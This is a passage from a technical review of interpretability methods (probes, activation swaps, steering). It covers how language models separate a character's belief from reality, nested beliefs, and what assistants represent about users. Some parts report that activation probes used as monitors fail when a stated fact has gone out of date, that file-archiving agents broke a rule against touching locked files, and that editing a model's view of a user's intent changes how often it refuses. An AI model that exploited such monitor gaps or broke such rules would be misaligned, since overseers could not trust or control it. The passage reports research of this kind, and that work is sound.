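On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the same token distinguished colours in the clause about Anna's belief from colours in the clause about reality with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 1.000 at layers 1 to 28. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. Yet in the same model, the transfer between the two questions was 0.92. The swaps show that the value slot doesn't separate belief from reality, although the probe alone might suggest that it does.

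The probe's perfect score isn't surprising, because the words just before the colour already show which clause it belongs to. The model may still use the clause information that the probe detects to locate the right colour when the question comes. DAS would miss directions used this way because the researchers trained it to find the directions that change the colour in the answer. Swapping only the directions that distinguish the two clauses would test whether the model uses them.

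The value slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on beliefs inferred from which painter a character saw. In the base models, each subspace had 0.74 to 0.97 times as much effect on the other kind of belief as on the kind it was trained on. The two subspaces have eight dimensions each but share only about three, which apparently account for most of the common effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio was 0.89 from inferred to stated beliefs but only 0.47 from stated to inferred beliefs.

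### The question selects belief or reality

The separation appears at the last token of the question. Suppose the recipient text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. The cup is". The models usually complete it with "red". The donor text states a belief about a different object and colour, for example that a box is green. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace at the last token and swapped in the donor's values. The answer would be "green" if the swap carried over the colour, and "blue" if it carried over only the instruction to read out a belief.

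The answer became the recipient's own believed colour in 100% of cases. The reverse swap, from a donor that states a fact into a question that would otherwise get the believed colour, produced the real colour just as reliably. The researchers call the two subspaces routers. As with "beer" in the restaurant stories, the result is an answer that neither text produces on its own, which shows that the swap transfers a choice between belief and reality rather than a colour.

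An edit that simply switched the model's answer to the other colour would also pass this test. Such an edit should work in both directions, but the two routers aren't interchangeable. The last column of the table gives the wrong router's largest effect as a fraction of the right router's effect.

| Model | Colour token: transfer between the two questions | Question: right router | Question: wrong router |
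|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 100% | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 100% | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 100% | 0.01 |

Across all the models tested, the wrong router recovered at most 0.28 of the effect, below the limit of 0.30 that the researchers had set before they ran Mistral and OLMo.

They also removed each router during ordinary runs, without any donor. This replaces the activation h with

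$$h' = h - RR^{\top}h.$$

On OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on the question about Anna from 0.956 to 0.000, and the model tended to give the real colour instead. Removing the reality router reduced accuracy on the question about the cup from 1.000 to 0.022. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same removals reduced the two scores from 0.60 to 0.00 and from 0.77 to 0.02. The models must depend on these directions in normal use, because removing directions that only allowed an answer to be forced from outside wouldn't have this effect.

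Removing a random eight-dimensional subspace, or the other question's router, changed the results by less than 0.01 on OLMo. The random subspace is a rather weak control because removing it may be a much smaller edit than removing the router. OLMo-2-7B has 4,096 numbers per activation, so a random eight-dimensional subspace contains on average about 0.2% of an activation's squared length. The other router is the better control because it also strongly affects answers.

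One control failed. If a question already asks what Anna thinks, swapping in the belief router's values from a text about another belief should not change the answer. On Qwen, the swap partly disrupted the answer. On Mistral, the answer stayed the same 66.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for a random swap, a difference too small to be informative. Steele and colleagues attribute the Qwen failure to donor texts that produce slightly unusual activations. This control would have been the most direct test of whether the edit only switches colours. The failure doesn't affect the removal experiments, which use no donor texts.

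The swaps and removals cover only models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and a small set of sentence templates. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced". But the 7B Qwen models were accurate enough on both questions in only one of five samples of stories, while the 14B model was accurate enough in all five. The results therefore support a claim about how these models separate belief from reality in short, explicit statements. They don't show whether the same routers work in a long conversation, where the model has to infer the belief from what someone has said.

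The routers resemble the pointers in the restaurant stories, since both specify what later layers fetch. Steele and colleagues suggest this connection but note that confirming it would require editing the attention queries and keys directly.

### Nested beliefs

A nested belief question, such as "What does Anna think Ben thinks?", adds another layer of belief. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Steele and colleagues found that a subspace trained on ordinary belief questions recovered 0.90 of its effect on nested ones, and transfer in the other direction was 1.00. They conclude that both kinds of belief use the same value slot.

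However, in their standard story, what Anna thinks Ben thinks is the same as what Ben thinks, so a model that ignored Anna would still answer correctly. The high transfer could just mean that the model was answering the same question twice. A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-14B avoided this problem with stories in which the nested belief, the ordinary belief and reality all had different values. The nested question had its own router, and neither router affected the other's question. This is better evidence for a distinct nested belief, though it comes from a single model.

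*Beyond Belief Nesting* shows how common such shortcuts are. Suppose four people watch someone move a cake and all know that the others watched. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers, but knowing about that one move is enough to answer it. In Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, only 2.5% of the four-layer questions required a different event for each layer. On 1,000 new questions that require this, four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on one-layer questions and 20.0% on four-layer questions. With extended reasoning, the four-layer average was 60.5%.

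The researchers then took two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the story at a time. They measured how much less likely the original answer became. For correct answers, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question lowered the log-probability by 16.7 nats on Gemma and 12.1 on Qwen. A drop of 12.1 nats makes an answer about 180,000 times less likely. Blocking a paragraph that settled only a shorter version of the question lowered the log-probability by 0.5 nats or less.

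Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. In these cases, the paragraph that settled the shorter question had the largest effect 81% of the time on Gemma and 90% on Qwen, while the paragraph that settled the full question had little effect. The models were therefore relying on evidence about a different belief from the one in the question. An experimenter who tested only whether an edit to "the belief" changed the answer could mistake this error for tracking the full chain of beliefs.

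The study also swapped activations between pairs of three-layer questions that differed in one person's name. Information about that person moved directly from the name to the final token, with little sign of passing through the other names. This is consistent with the language model collecting the names separately and then searching for the relevant event. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out the model forming nested representations somewhere along the way.

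### Belief heads in small models

Researchers can also remove whole attention heads instead of swapping activations. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that generates hypotheses about how models work and tests them experimentally. In one project, the system looked for heads that handle belief in small open-weight models. In a typical text, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the question is either where he thinks it is (Los Angeles) or where it really is (New Jersey).

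The system ranked heads by how sensitive the correct answers were to their parameters and set the output of the top heads to zero. In Pythia-1B, removing a single head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the factual question under the conflicting belief stayed at 0.71. Removing three other heads had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy on the factual question from 0.78 to 0.21 and raising accuracy on the belief to 1.00. Neither removal did much harm to the model's general ability to predict text, and removing random heads changed little.

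This double dissociation shows that the two questions depend on different heads, but those heads may be unrelated to belief. The text mentions Los Angeles and never New Jersey, so a model can answer every question about James by copying the place from the text. To answer the factual question, it has to recall the fact instead. Removing a copying head would therefore lower the score on questions about James, and removing heads that support recall would lower the factual score and raise the score on James, which matches the experiment's results.

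Wang and colleagues also followed Pythia-1B through its training. Its ability to report James's belief was already strong after 2,000 steps, while its ability to keep to the facts developed later and more gradually. They interpret this as two belief mechanisms forming. The order would also make sense if the model learned to copy from its context before it became good at recalling facts.

Localisation was harder in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the researchers found a single head for James's belief, but keeping to the facts involved 25 heads. To separate belief from copying, the text could say that James believes the final is in Los Angeles and Mary believes it is in New Jersey. If the head in layer 4 only copies a place from the text, removing it should impair answers about both people. If it represents whose belief is whose, replacing its output with that from a matched text in which the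 two have exchanged beliefs should make the model confuse James with Mary.

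## Ways an edit misleads, and how to read probe and edit results together

An edit can change a model's answer about Anna even if the model never uses the edited directions to track her belief. It can also leave the answer unchanged when the model does use information about her belief. Most of these errors have a known check, though some checks are less reliable than they seem.

### Edits that disturb the model

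A large enough push may change the answer just by disturbing the model. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion to the study of Anna's cup, used texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Steering Qwen2.5-3B along a difference of means changed the answer to the painting's colour in 48% of cases, but steering along 20 random directions of the same size also did so in 16% to 58% of cases, with an average of 40%.

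A single random direction would have been a poor baseline, because three draws under identical conditions ranged from 2% to 57%. The researchers also picked the best strength separately for each random direction, as they had for the real one, which would otherwise have had an unfair advantage. A direction no better than random has a one-in-21 chance (about 5%) of beating all 20 random ones, so 20 is close to the minimum for a convincing comparison.

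An edit can beat the random baseline without being specific to the fact it targets. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied AI agents that archive log files and must leave locked files alone. They steered Qwen3-8B along probe directions for whether a particular file was locked. In four of the 36 settings they tried, the edit shifted the answer about that file more than any of the 24 random directions did, but it shifted the answers about other files by 0.68 to 1.23 times as much. In a story about Anna, the equivalent would be an edit meant to change the answer about what she believes that also changes the answer about what Ben believes.

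### Edits that switch on an unused pathway

Some edits work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To see how, consider a swap along a single direction d of length one. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, it changes the output by approximately

$$(d \cdot \Delta)\,(w \cdot d).$$

Here Δ is the donor's activation minus the recipient's, and w is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each number of the activation. The first factor is how far the two activations differ along d, and the second is how strongly the output responds to a change along d. The formula helps explain swaps but can't replace them, because gradient estimates can be badly wrong when later layers respond nonlinearly, as Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies*.

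A direction's two factors can come from unrelated sources. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input. The network turns the input x into three numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5.

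| Direction of the swap | Difference along it | Response of the output | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| h₃ | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4 |
| h₁ against h₂ | 2.83 | −1.41 | −4 |

Swapping h₁ and h₂ together, without changing h₃, changes the output from 1 to 5, as swapping h₃ does. It does this by setting h₂ to 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run. An experimenter who saw only the changed output would conclude that the network stores its input in this direction.

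Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to" with "Mary". The donor was the same sentence with the first two names in reverse order. The researchers measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" each swap removed. They used DAS to train a direction inside the small neural network of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. Swapping along this direction removed 46.7% of the preference.

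Inside that layer, 3,072 numbers feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions can't affect anything later. After the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions, the swap reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Most of the original effect had therefore depended on the part they removed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects sound directions. If they apply it to h₃ in the tiny network, the swap changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of its original effect. However, they don't rescale the shortened direction to length one, as the formula for a swap assumes. (They expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but working through the swap with the rescaled direction gives 5 again.)

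Their objection still applies in another form. The tiny network has only one output, so what remains of any direction after the removal points the same way. With rescaling, h₃ and the misleading direction both keep their full effect. Without it, h₃ keeps 20% and the misleading direction 40%, so the test can't identify the sound direction here in either case. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction in this network artificial, because rotating the three numbers would swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2 the remainder can point in many ways, so the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is more informative.

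Wu and colleagues also point out that swapping along the GPT-2 direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of the sentences without an edit. They count this as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change it. Their account of how models work seems right, but few researchers would have claimed success from 4.2%. The example shows that the problem can occur in a real model, but it is weaker evidence that the problem would produce a convincing false result.

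Removing a direction from an ordinary run can also switch on the unused pathway. Removing h₂ alone avoids this, because h₂ is already 0. But removing the combined direction from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes 0 whatever the input was.

The removal test on OLMo-2 therefore doesn't rule out this explanation by itself, and it is weaker evidence than it first appears that the model normally depends on the routers. However, the test edits the activation passed between layers, and Makelov and colleagues argue that such edits are less prone to this problem than edits inside a layer.

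### Learned swaps that do too much

The GPT-2 experiment shows a simpler way an edit can mislead. When the researchers swapped all 3,072 numbers at once, the preference for "Mary" grew by only 8%, but changing a single direction in the same place greatly reduced it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend this comparison for every learned swap, because swapping the whole activation requires no training and transfers only what the model computed. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the tiny network, h₃ and the two combined directions contribute 4, 4 and −4, which add up to 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way.

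Edits often move a model's answer further than replacing the entire input does. On a set of movie reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to the training objective, since the usual form of distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, it came close across fourteen models.

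Inside the network, learned directions also had effects at places where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. Someone who used learned directions to search every layer and token for Anna's belief could easily report a location that the model doesn't use.

A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation and still be one the model uses. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on the activation that layer 8 passes on, and concluded from further tests that GPT-2 uses it. It scored 140.7% on their measure, against 123.6% for the whole activation. But a larger effect is not better evidence. In the restaurant stories, the learned subspaces had the same effects as whole activations, as one would hope.

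A search can also be too flexible. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if researchers can transform activations in any way before a swap, they can match any network to any algorithm. A complicated transformation could compute Anna's belief from the words of the story, just as an overly powerful probe can.

Steele and colleagues reply that DAS uses only linear maps. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sutter and colleagues also observed that linear maps sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy and may "learn the task" (quoted by Tanyel and Ayvaz).

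Testing an edit on new kinds of text is a better defence. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be blue", and applied it unchanged to others, including beliefs and past events. They scored the results on a scale where 0 was the effect of a random subspace and 1 was the trained subspace's effect on the kind of text used for training. They decided in advance that 0.7 would count as success. The average scores were 0.73 on Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 on Falcon3-3B. A subspace that merely fitted its training texts would have been unlikely to work on the others.

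But the same result weakens the case that the subspace is specific to minds. If the subspace works for paintings, hypotheticals, yesterday and Anna's belief, it may mark any context in which the cup has a different colour. The model could still use it to select the colour Anna has in mind, and the claim that the model uses the information as hers requires only that. A story in which Anna and Ben hold different beliefs would be a stricter test, because an edit that only selected "a context other than reality" would not distinguish Anna's belief from Ben's.

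The edit may also write the answer word straight into the activation. In one experiment by Steele and colleagues, a swap along a single random direction produced the painting's colour in 58% of cases, which they attribute to the donor's colour leaking through. Swaps along one learned direction reached 88%, and swaps along four reached 100%, so only the margin above 58% counts as evidence.

To rule out leakage, the donor should have a colour that matches neither answer in the recipient text, as in the earlier test with the green box. The companion study repeated this check on three sizes of Qwen2.5, using paintings, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 13% of answers.

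### Edits that miss information the model uses

An edit can leave the answer unchanged because of the back-up mechanisms that Harding warned about. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who observed these mechanisms in large language models. In a related case from the restaurant stories, two swaps worked together in some layers where neither worked alone. An experimenter who tried only one swap might have concluded that the model ignores who can see whom.

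Information can also be spread over several tokens without any backup. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Swapping the activation at either word in layer 2 moves the answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer. If two texts line up token for token, swapping every token's activation at one layer must produce exactly the output of the text that supplied the activations. When the full swap does this but single-token swaps do little, the experimenter knows to swap tokens in groups.

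The right token to test also depends on the layer. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was locked and swapped activations between prompts that differed in one word, "locked" or "unlocked". Up to layer 14, the largest effect came from the token that stated the fact. At layers 16 to 22 it came from the tokens of the question, and after that from the final token. A test of only the final token at layer 12 would have missed information that the model used in later layers.

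An edit may also be too weak. The experimenter can increase the strength of steering, but the size of a swap depends on how much the donor and recipient differ along the chosen direction. A swap along a badly chosen direction may therefore barely change the activation.

The file agents provide the clearest example of such a direction. Mouseli and Moayedi trained a logistic probe on the final token of the question. From layer 22 onwards, it recovered the state of the lock on new prompts with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. They then swapped activations along the probe's direction and measured how much of the difference between the two answers the swap reproduced:

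$$R = \frac{x_{\text{edited}} - x_{\text{recipient}}}{x_{\text{donor}} - x_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

Here x is the log-probability of "locked" minus that of "unlocked". R is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if it reproduces the donor's answer. Swapping along the probe's direction gave an R of at most 0.02. Swapping along the mean difference between paired prompts gave roughly the same R as swapping the whole activation, and swapping along random directions had no effect. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the mean difference.

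These results are consistent because a probe can use a small difference if it is reliable, while a swap needs a large difference to change the output. Suppose that locked and unlocked prompts differ by 0.1 along one direction, with noise of 0.02, and by 10 along another, with noise of 5. A probe along the first direction separates the prompts almost perfectly, while a probe along the second has an AUC of only about 0.92. But a swap along the second direction moves the activation a hundred times further. The output may also be less sensitive to the first direction, which would further weaken the effect of a swap along it.

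The state of a lock isn't anyone's private knowledge, so this study isn't direct evidence about beliefs. Also, at the final token in the late layers, the difference of means may mostly represent the answer word itself. The comparison still shows that editing along a nearly perfect probe's direction can have almost no effect on the answer the probe predicts. Researchers should therefore try the difference of means and a swap of the whole activation before concluding that a model doesn't use the information a probe has found.

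### What a model states and what it acts on

Experimenters also have to measure behaviour that matches the claim. Steele and colleagues gave models a text that states one colour and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the model's answer about the colour and another to change its answer about the person. The table shows how often each edit changed each answer.

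| Model and subspace | Colour named | Person chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on the colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on the person | 29% | 100% |

On Qwen, the edit changed the colour the model named but not the person it chose, so an experimenter who tested only the named colour could have wrongly claimed full control over what the model takes the colour to be. Steele and colleagues conclude that the reported value and the value used for reasoning run through separate subspaces. The separation is less clean on Falcon3, and Pythia-2.8B couldn't apply the rule at all. Each result comes from a single training run, and the texts contain stated colours rather than beliefs.

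A less interesting explanation is also possible: one edit may have written in a colour word and the other a name, because each search rewarded changes to only one kind of answer. A recipient text with the opposite rule could help decide between these explanations. Suppose the donor's object is blue and goes to Anna, but in the recipient text blue objects go to Ben. The answer should be "Ben" if the swap carries the colour that the model reasons with, and "Anna" if it carries the name.

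The file agents showed a similar split between answers and actions. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B the same history and asked either whether a file was locked or what its next command was. In the middle layers, swapping the part of the history after the stated lock value reproduced up to 57% of the difference in the command's log-probability, but at most 19% of the difference in the answer. In a related experiment at the last token before the command, the directions that controlled the answer reproduced at most 2% of the effect on the command.

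Part of this split may come from the prompts. When a question follows the history, the model can copy the lock's state to the question's tokens early on, so swapping the history afterwards is too late to change the answer. A bare request for a command has fewer tokens to copy the state to. The result means that an edit tested on a question may not affect an action, even if the model has only one record of the lock.

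A large effect on an action can also reflect outdated information. In some histories, a later event had reversed the lock, but both the model's answer and its command still followed the old value. Swapping the history reproduced 81% of the difference in the command in these cases. The edit correctly identified the information the action depended on, but that information was out of date. Similarly, in a story where Anna has since seen the red cup, an edit might find a record of her earlier belief that still guides the model. This would show that the model uses the record, but not that it knows what Anna thinks now.

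### Verdicts for the four claims

The table below combines probe and edit results for the story of Anna's cup. It assumes that the probe beats a text baseline that uses word order and that any successful edit has passed the checks for false positives.

| Probe | Edit | Decodable | Used | Used as Anna's | Report agrees with use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | None tried | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
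| Succeeds | No effect along the probe's direction | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Succeeds | No effect from swapping whole activations wherever the probe succeeds | Yes | Unlikely at these tokens and layers | Unlikely there | Open |
| Succeeds | Changes answers about Anna and the cup alike | Yes | Yes | No, for these directions | Open |
| Succeeds | Changes only answers about Anna, as predicted | Yes | Yes | Yes, for such questions | Open |
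| Succeeds | Changes answers about Anna and the model's action towards her, in matching ways | Yes | Yes | Yes, if answers about the cup stay the same | Supported |
| Succeeds | Changes what the model states about Anna but not how it acts, or the reverse | Yes | Yes, for one of the two | Depends on answers about the cup | Evidence against |
| Fails | Changes only answers about Anna, as predicted | Yes, in a form that this probe missed | Yes | Yes, for such questions | Open |

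Before counting a result as "evidence against", the experimenter should change Anna's belief in the text and confirm that both the statement and the action change. If the action in the story doesn't depend on her belief, no edit to that belief should change it.

None of the experiments on other people's beliefs described so far tests the same edit on both what a model says about someone and how the model itself acts towards that person. The fourth claim therefore remains open, even for the models in which researchers have traced belief most closely.

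### Whether a probe can be enough

A probe is enough when the question is only whether information is present in the activations. Suppose a company passes a model's activations to an outside contractor. If a probe can decode a user's secret from them, the contractor could train one and learn the secret. This is true whether or not the model ever uses the secret, so there is no need to test that with an edit. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the secret is safe, because a better probe might find it.

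A probe can also show that a model has enough information to do better than it does. In the matrix games, the best response to the decoded belief usually beat the model's own play. This is a reason to look for ways to get the model to use that information, or to have another program read the probe and choose the move.

Making the information easier to reach wouldn't necessarily help the model itself do better. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every file's lock just before it chose a command. The share of attempted moves and deletions that broke the rule fell from 49% to 32%, but the model made 101 attempts instead of 43, so violations rose from 21 to 32. When the model reasoned in writing first, it made only three violations.

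Probing alone could also be enough for monitoring, where a probe has to predict what a model will do but needn't show why, as long as the correlation holds. It may fail in the cases that matter most. Probes on Qwen3-8B had an average AUC of about 0.9 on histories in which the last stated lock value was still correct, but the average fell to between 0.54 and 0.61 when later events had made that value wrong. A monitor for Anna's belief could likewise do well on stories in which she is right and fail on those in which she is mistaken.

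Showing that a model uses information arguably doesn't always require editing its activations. When the answer changed with which painter Carol saw, it clearly depended on what the text said about her. Changing the text is easier than changing activations and avoids problems such as unused pathways. It is also the better test of whether a model's behaviour responds to what someone has seen.

But changing the text doesn't show which activations carry the information. A good probe and a good behavioural result together show that the information is present and that the answer depends on the corresponding part of the text. The model may still produce the answer through directions that the probe doesn't read. To claim that the model uses the representation the probe found, researchers have to edit that representation.

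## What assistants represent about their users

In the story of the cup, the text determines what Anna believes, so researchers can label every story correctly. They have no such labels for real users. If a cardiologist asks an assistant about chest pain in plain words, and the assistant starts by explaining what an artery is, it has apparently taken her for a layperson. A probe for what the model represents about her should therefore return "layperson", even though she isn't one.

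A probe trained on users' true professions would learn to output "cardiologist" if anything in the activations indicated that the user was one, even a turn of phrase that had no effect on the model's answer. Suppose 50 of 100 users are experts, and the model represents 20 of the experts as laypeople but represents everyone else correctly. A probe that identifies all 100 users correctly would match the model's representation of only 80, and would be wrong about how the model represents the 20 users whose treatment most needs explaining. The same problem affects the probes that Sobotka and colleagues trained on opponents' true cards.

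Researchers cannot look up a model's view of a user, so they need a substitute. They can write conversations in which the user's attributes are obvious, ask the model about the user, or observe how it treats the user. These methods can give different results for the same model.

### The TalkTuner dashboard

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows a model's apparent representation of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change these values and see how the answers changed. To train the probes behind the panel, the researchers had language models play users with assigned attributes. The training labels therefore record the assigned attributes, not what the model represented about the user. The two probably match when a simulated child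 talks about dinosaurs, but they may not when a real user gives fewer clues.

The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and used the activation at its last token. For the control probes, they used the activation at the last token of the user's message, just before the model answers. Steering along the control probes' directions changed the answers more reliably, likely because the added sentence makes the model gather information about age at a token that doesn't exist in an ordinary conversation.

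When people tried the dashboard, its readings matched their true attributes 78% of the time after six turns. In the other 22%, the probe may have misread the model, or the model may have represented the user incorrectly. The model's behaviour can help distinguish these errors. If the dashboard wrongly shows "low income" and the model recommends hostels, the probe probably read the model correctly. Chen and colleagues observed that readings could be wrong about the user and still reflect how the model behaved.

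The same group extended the work to several open-weight chatbots in *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They first measured how user attributes in the text changed the probe's output, and then how changing the internal representation affected the answer. They report that the representation played a causal role in every model they tested, but warn that the measurement is difficult because the cues to a user's identity are subtle and come with confounding variables.

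### A view of the user or a continued topic

One such confounder is the topic of conversation. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations containing demographic cues, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, with matched conversations without them. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a direction v of length one for each kind of cue, then edited the activations with

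$$h' = h - \alpha\, v v^{\top} h.$$

In Qwen3-8B, in conversations with cues to both race and age, the edit reduced the share of films associated with the cued race by 12.8 percentage points. An equally large edit in a random direction changed it by only 0.1 points.

This result is for α = 5. The edit multiplies the activation's component along v by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 therefore removes the component, while α = 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large. The result shows that the direction can control recommendations, but the effect at α = 1 would be better evidence of how much the model normally relies on the direction.

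It is also unclear what the direction represents. After a conversation about Kwanzaa, a model may recommend films about Black families because it is continuing the topic, without representing the user as Black. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate these explanations, and they don't claim that the model infers anyone's identity. A useful control would be a user who mentions Kwanzaa because her neighbours celebrate it and then asks for films for herself. This would keep the topic the same but make the cue about someone other than the user.

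### Labels from the model's own answers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) get their labels by asking the model about the user. Their method uses two copies of the model, a teacher that reads the conversation and a student that doesn't.

1. After a conversation c, ask the model a multiple-choice question about an attribute a of the user, such as their income. Repeat it with different wordings and orders of the options, and average the probabilities to get a distribution b_a(c).
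2. Run the teacher on the conversation without the question, and take the activation h_T at the last token of one layer. Multiply it by a matrix A to compress it into a user vector v = Ah_T with 128 numbers.
3. Give the student only the question. At the same layer, change its activation from h_S to h_S + Bv, where the matrix B turns the user vector back into a full-sized activation.
4. Adjust A and B until the student's answers match the distributions from step 1. Both copies of the model stay unchanged.

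The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answer distributions, averaged over conversations and attributes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\left[\sum_k b_{a,k}(c)\,\log\frac{b_{a,k}(c)}{\hat b_{a,k}(c)}\right].$$

Here k runs over the possible answers, and b̂ is the student's distribution. The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the model gives "university" a probability of 0.8 given the conversation and the student gives it 0.5, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. The student gets information about the conversation only through v, so the search favours information that affects answers about the user.

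Five of the 13 attributes are demographic: gender, continent, education, income and political orientation. The others are trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, style of interaction, intent (benign or adversarial), complexity of reasoning, whether the user wants the truth or confirmation, emotional state, and preferred kind of evidence. The researchers used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 synthetic adversarial prompts. Many of the synthetic prompts have no human author, so when the model gives a gender or income for them, there is no true value to compare it with.

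Asking the model may lead it to form a view that it didn't have during the conversation, and the options don't include "no idea". On average, 72% to 78% of the answers to differently worded versions of a question matched the majority answer. For attributes with two options, which have four versions each, random answers would reach 69%. Some of the recorded beliefs may therefore be little more than a weak preference for one option. Answers about intent were much more stable, with 92% to 95% agreement.

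*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study posted on a forum, shows how much the choice of labels matters. Its probes accurately read the user's age group from Llama-3.2-3B's activations when the labels came from role-played conversations. When asked directly, the model mostly answered "child". The study concludes that the model has latent knowledge it can't report. Using the model's answers as labels would instead suggest that the model takes almost everyone for a child.

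Neither conclusion is reliable, because the question always listed "child" first and the study counted only the first age group in each reply. Steering the activations towards the correct age improved the answers, but this doesn't show that the model had already inferred the age, since steering towards "adult" should make "adult" more likely either way.

### How well the user vector reads and writes

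Holmov and colleagues first checked how much information the compression loses. They trained probes to predict the model's most probable answer for each attribute and scored them with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights each possible answer equally. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the user vector scored 0.67, compared with 0.70 on the full activation and 0.32 on random vectors.

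For steering, they computed the difference between the mean user vectors for two values of an attribute, such as users the model takes to be male and users it takes to be female, and added it to the model's activations through B. The table shows how often steering changed the model's multiple-choice answer about the target attribute, across 86 pairs of values with 50 conversations each.

| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random direction |
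|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector beats the random baseline on all three models, though much less clearly on Qwen, where random edits alone change more than a quarter of the answers. Where the edit enters the model also matters. When the researchers kept the user vector but replaced B with a random matrix of the same kind, the learned B did better on 85 of 86 pairs for Llama and 62 of 86 for Qwen.

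The comparison with raw activations favors A and B, because the search trained them to produce particular answers to the same multiple-choice questions used in the test. Steering with raw activations involved no such training. Some of the gap between 78% and 21% may come from training on the test format, just as a learned swap can move an answer further than swapping the whole activation does.

Evidence from ordinary behaviour would help. The researchers give examples in which the edit changes a story's protagonist or a film recommendation. They also report that changing a model's representation of the user's intent affects how often it refuses requests.

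The edits weren't very selective. On Llama, steering one attribute also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve. Some of this is reasonable, since a model that represents a user as richer may also change its estimate of their education. But the directions for trust, error tolerance, interaction style and intent were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical). Steering towards a trusting user is therefore almost the same edit as steering towards a benign one. An experimenter can't tell which of the two attributes changed an answer, or whether the model represents them separately at all.

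All the questions are also about the user. If someone asks for help with her father's tax return, the vector might describe her, her father or the general character of the conversation. An edit would show that the information is about the user only if it changed answers about her without changing answers about him.

### Stated and inferred attributes

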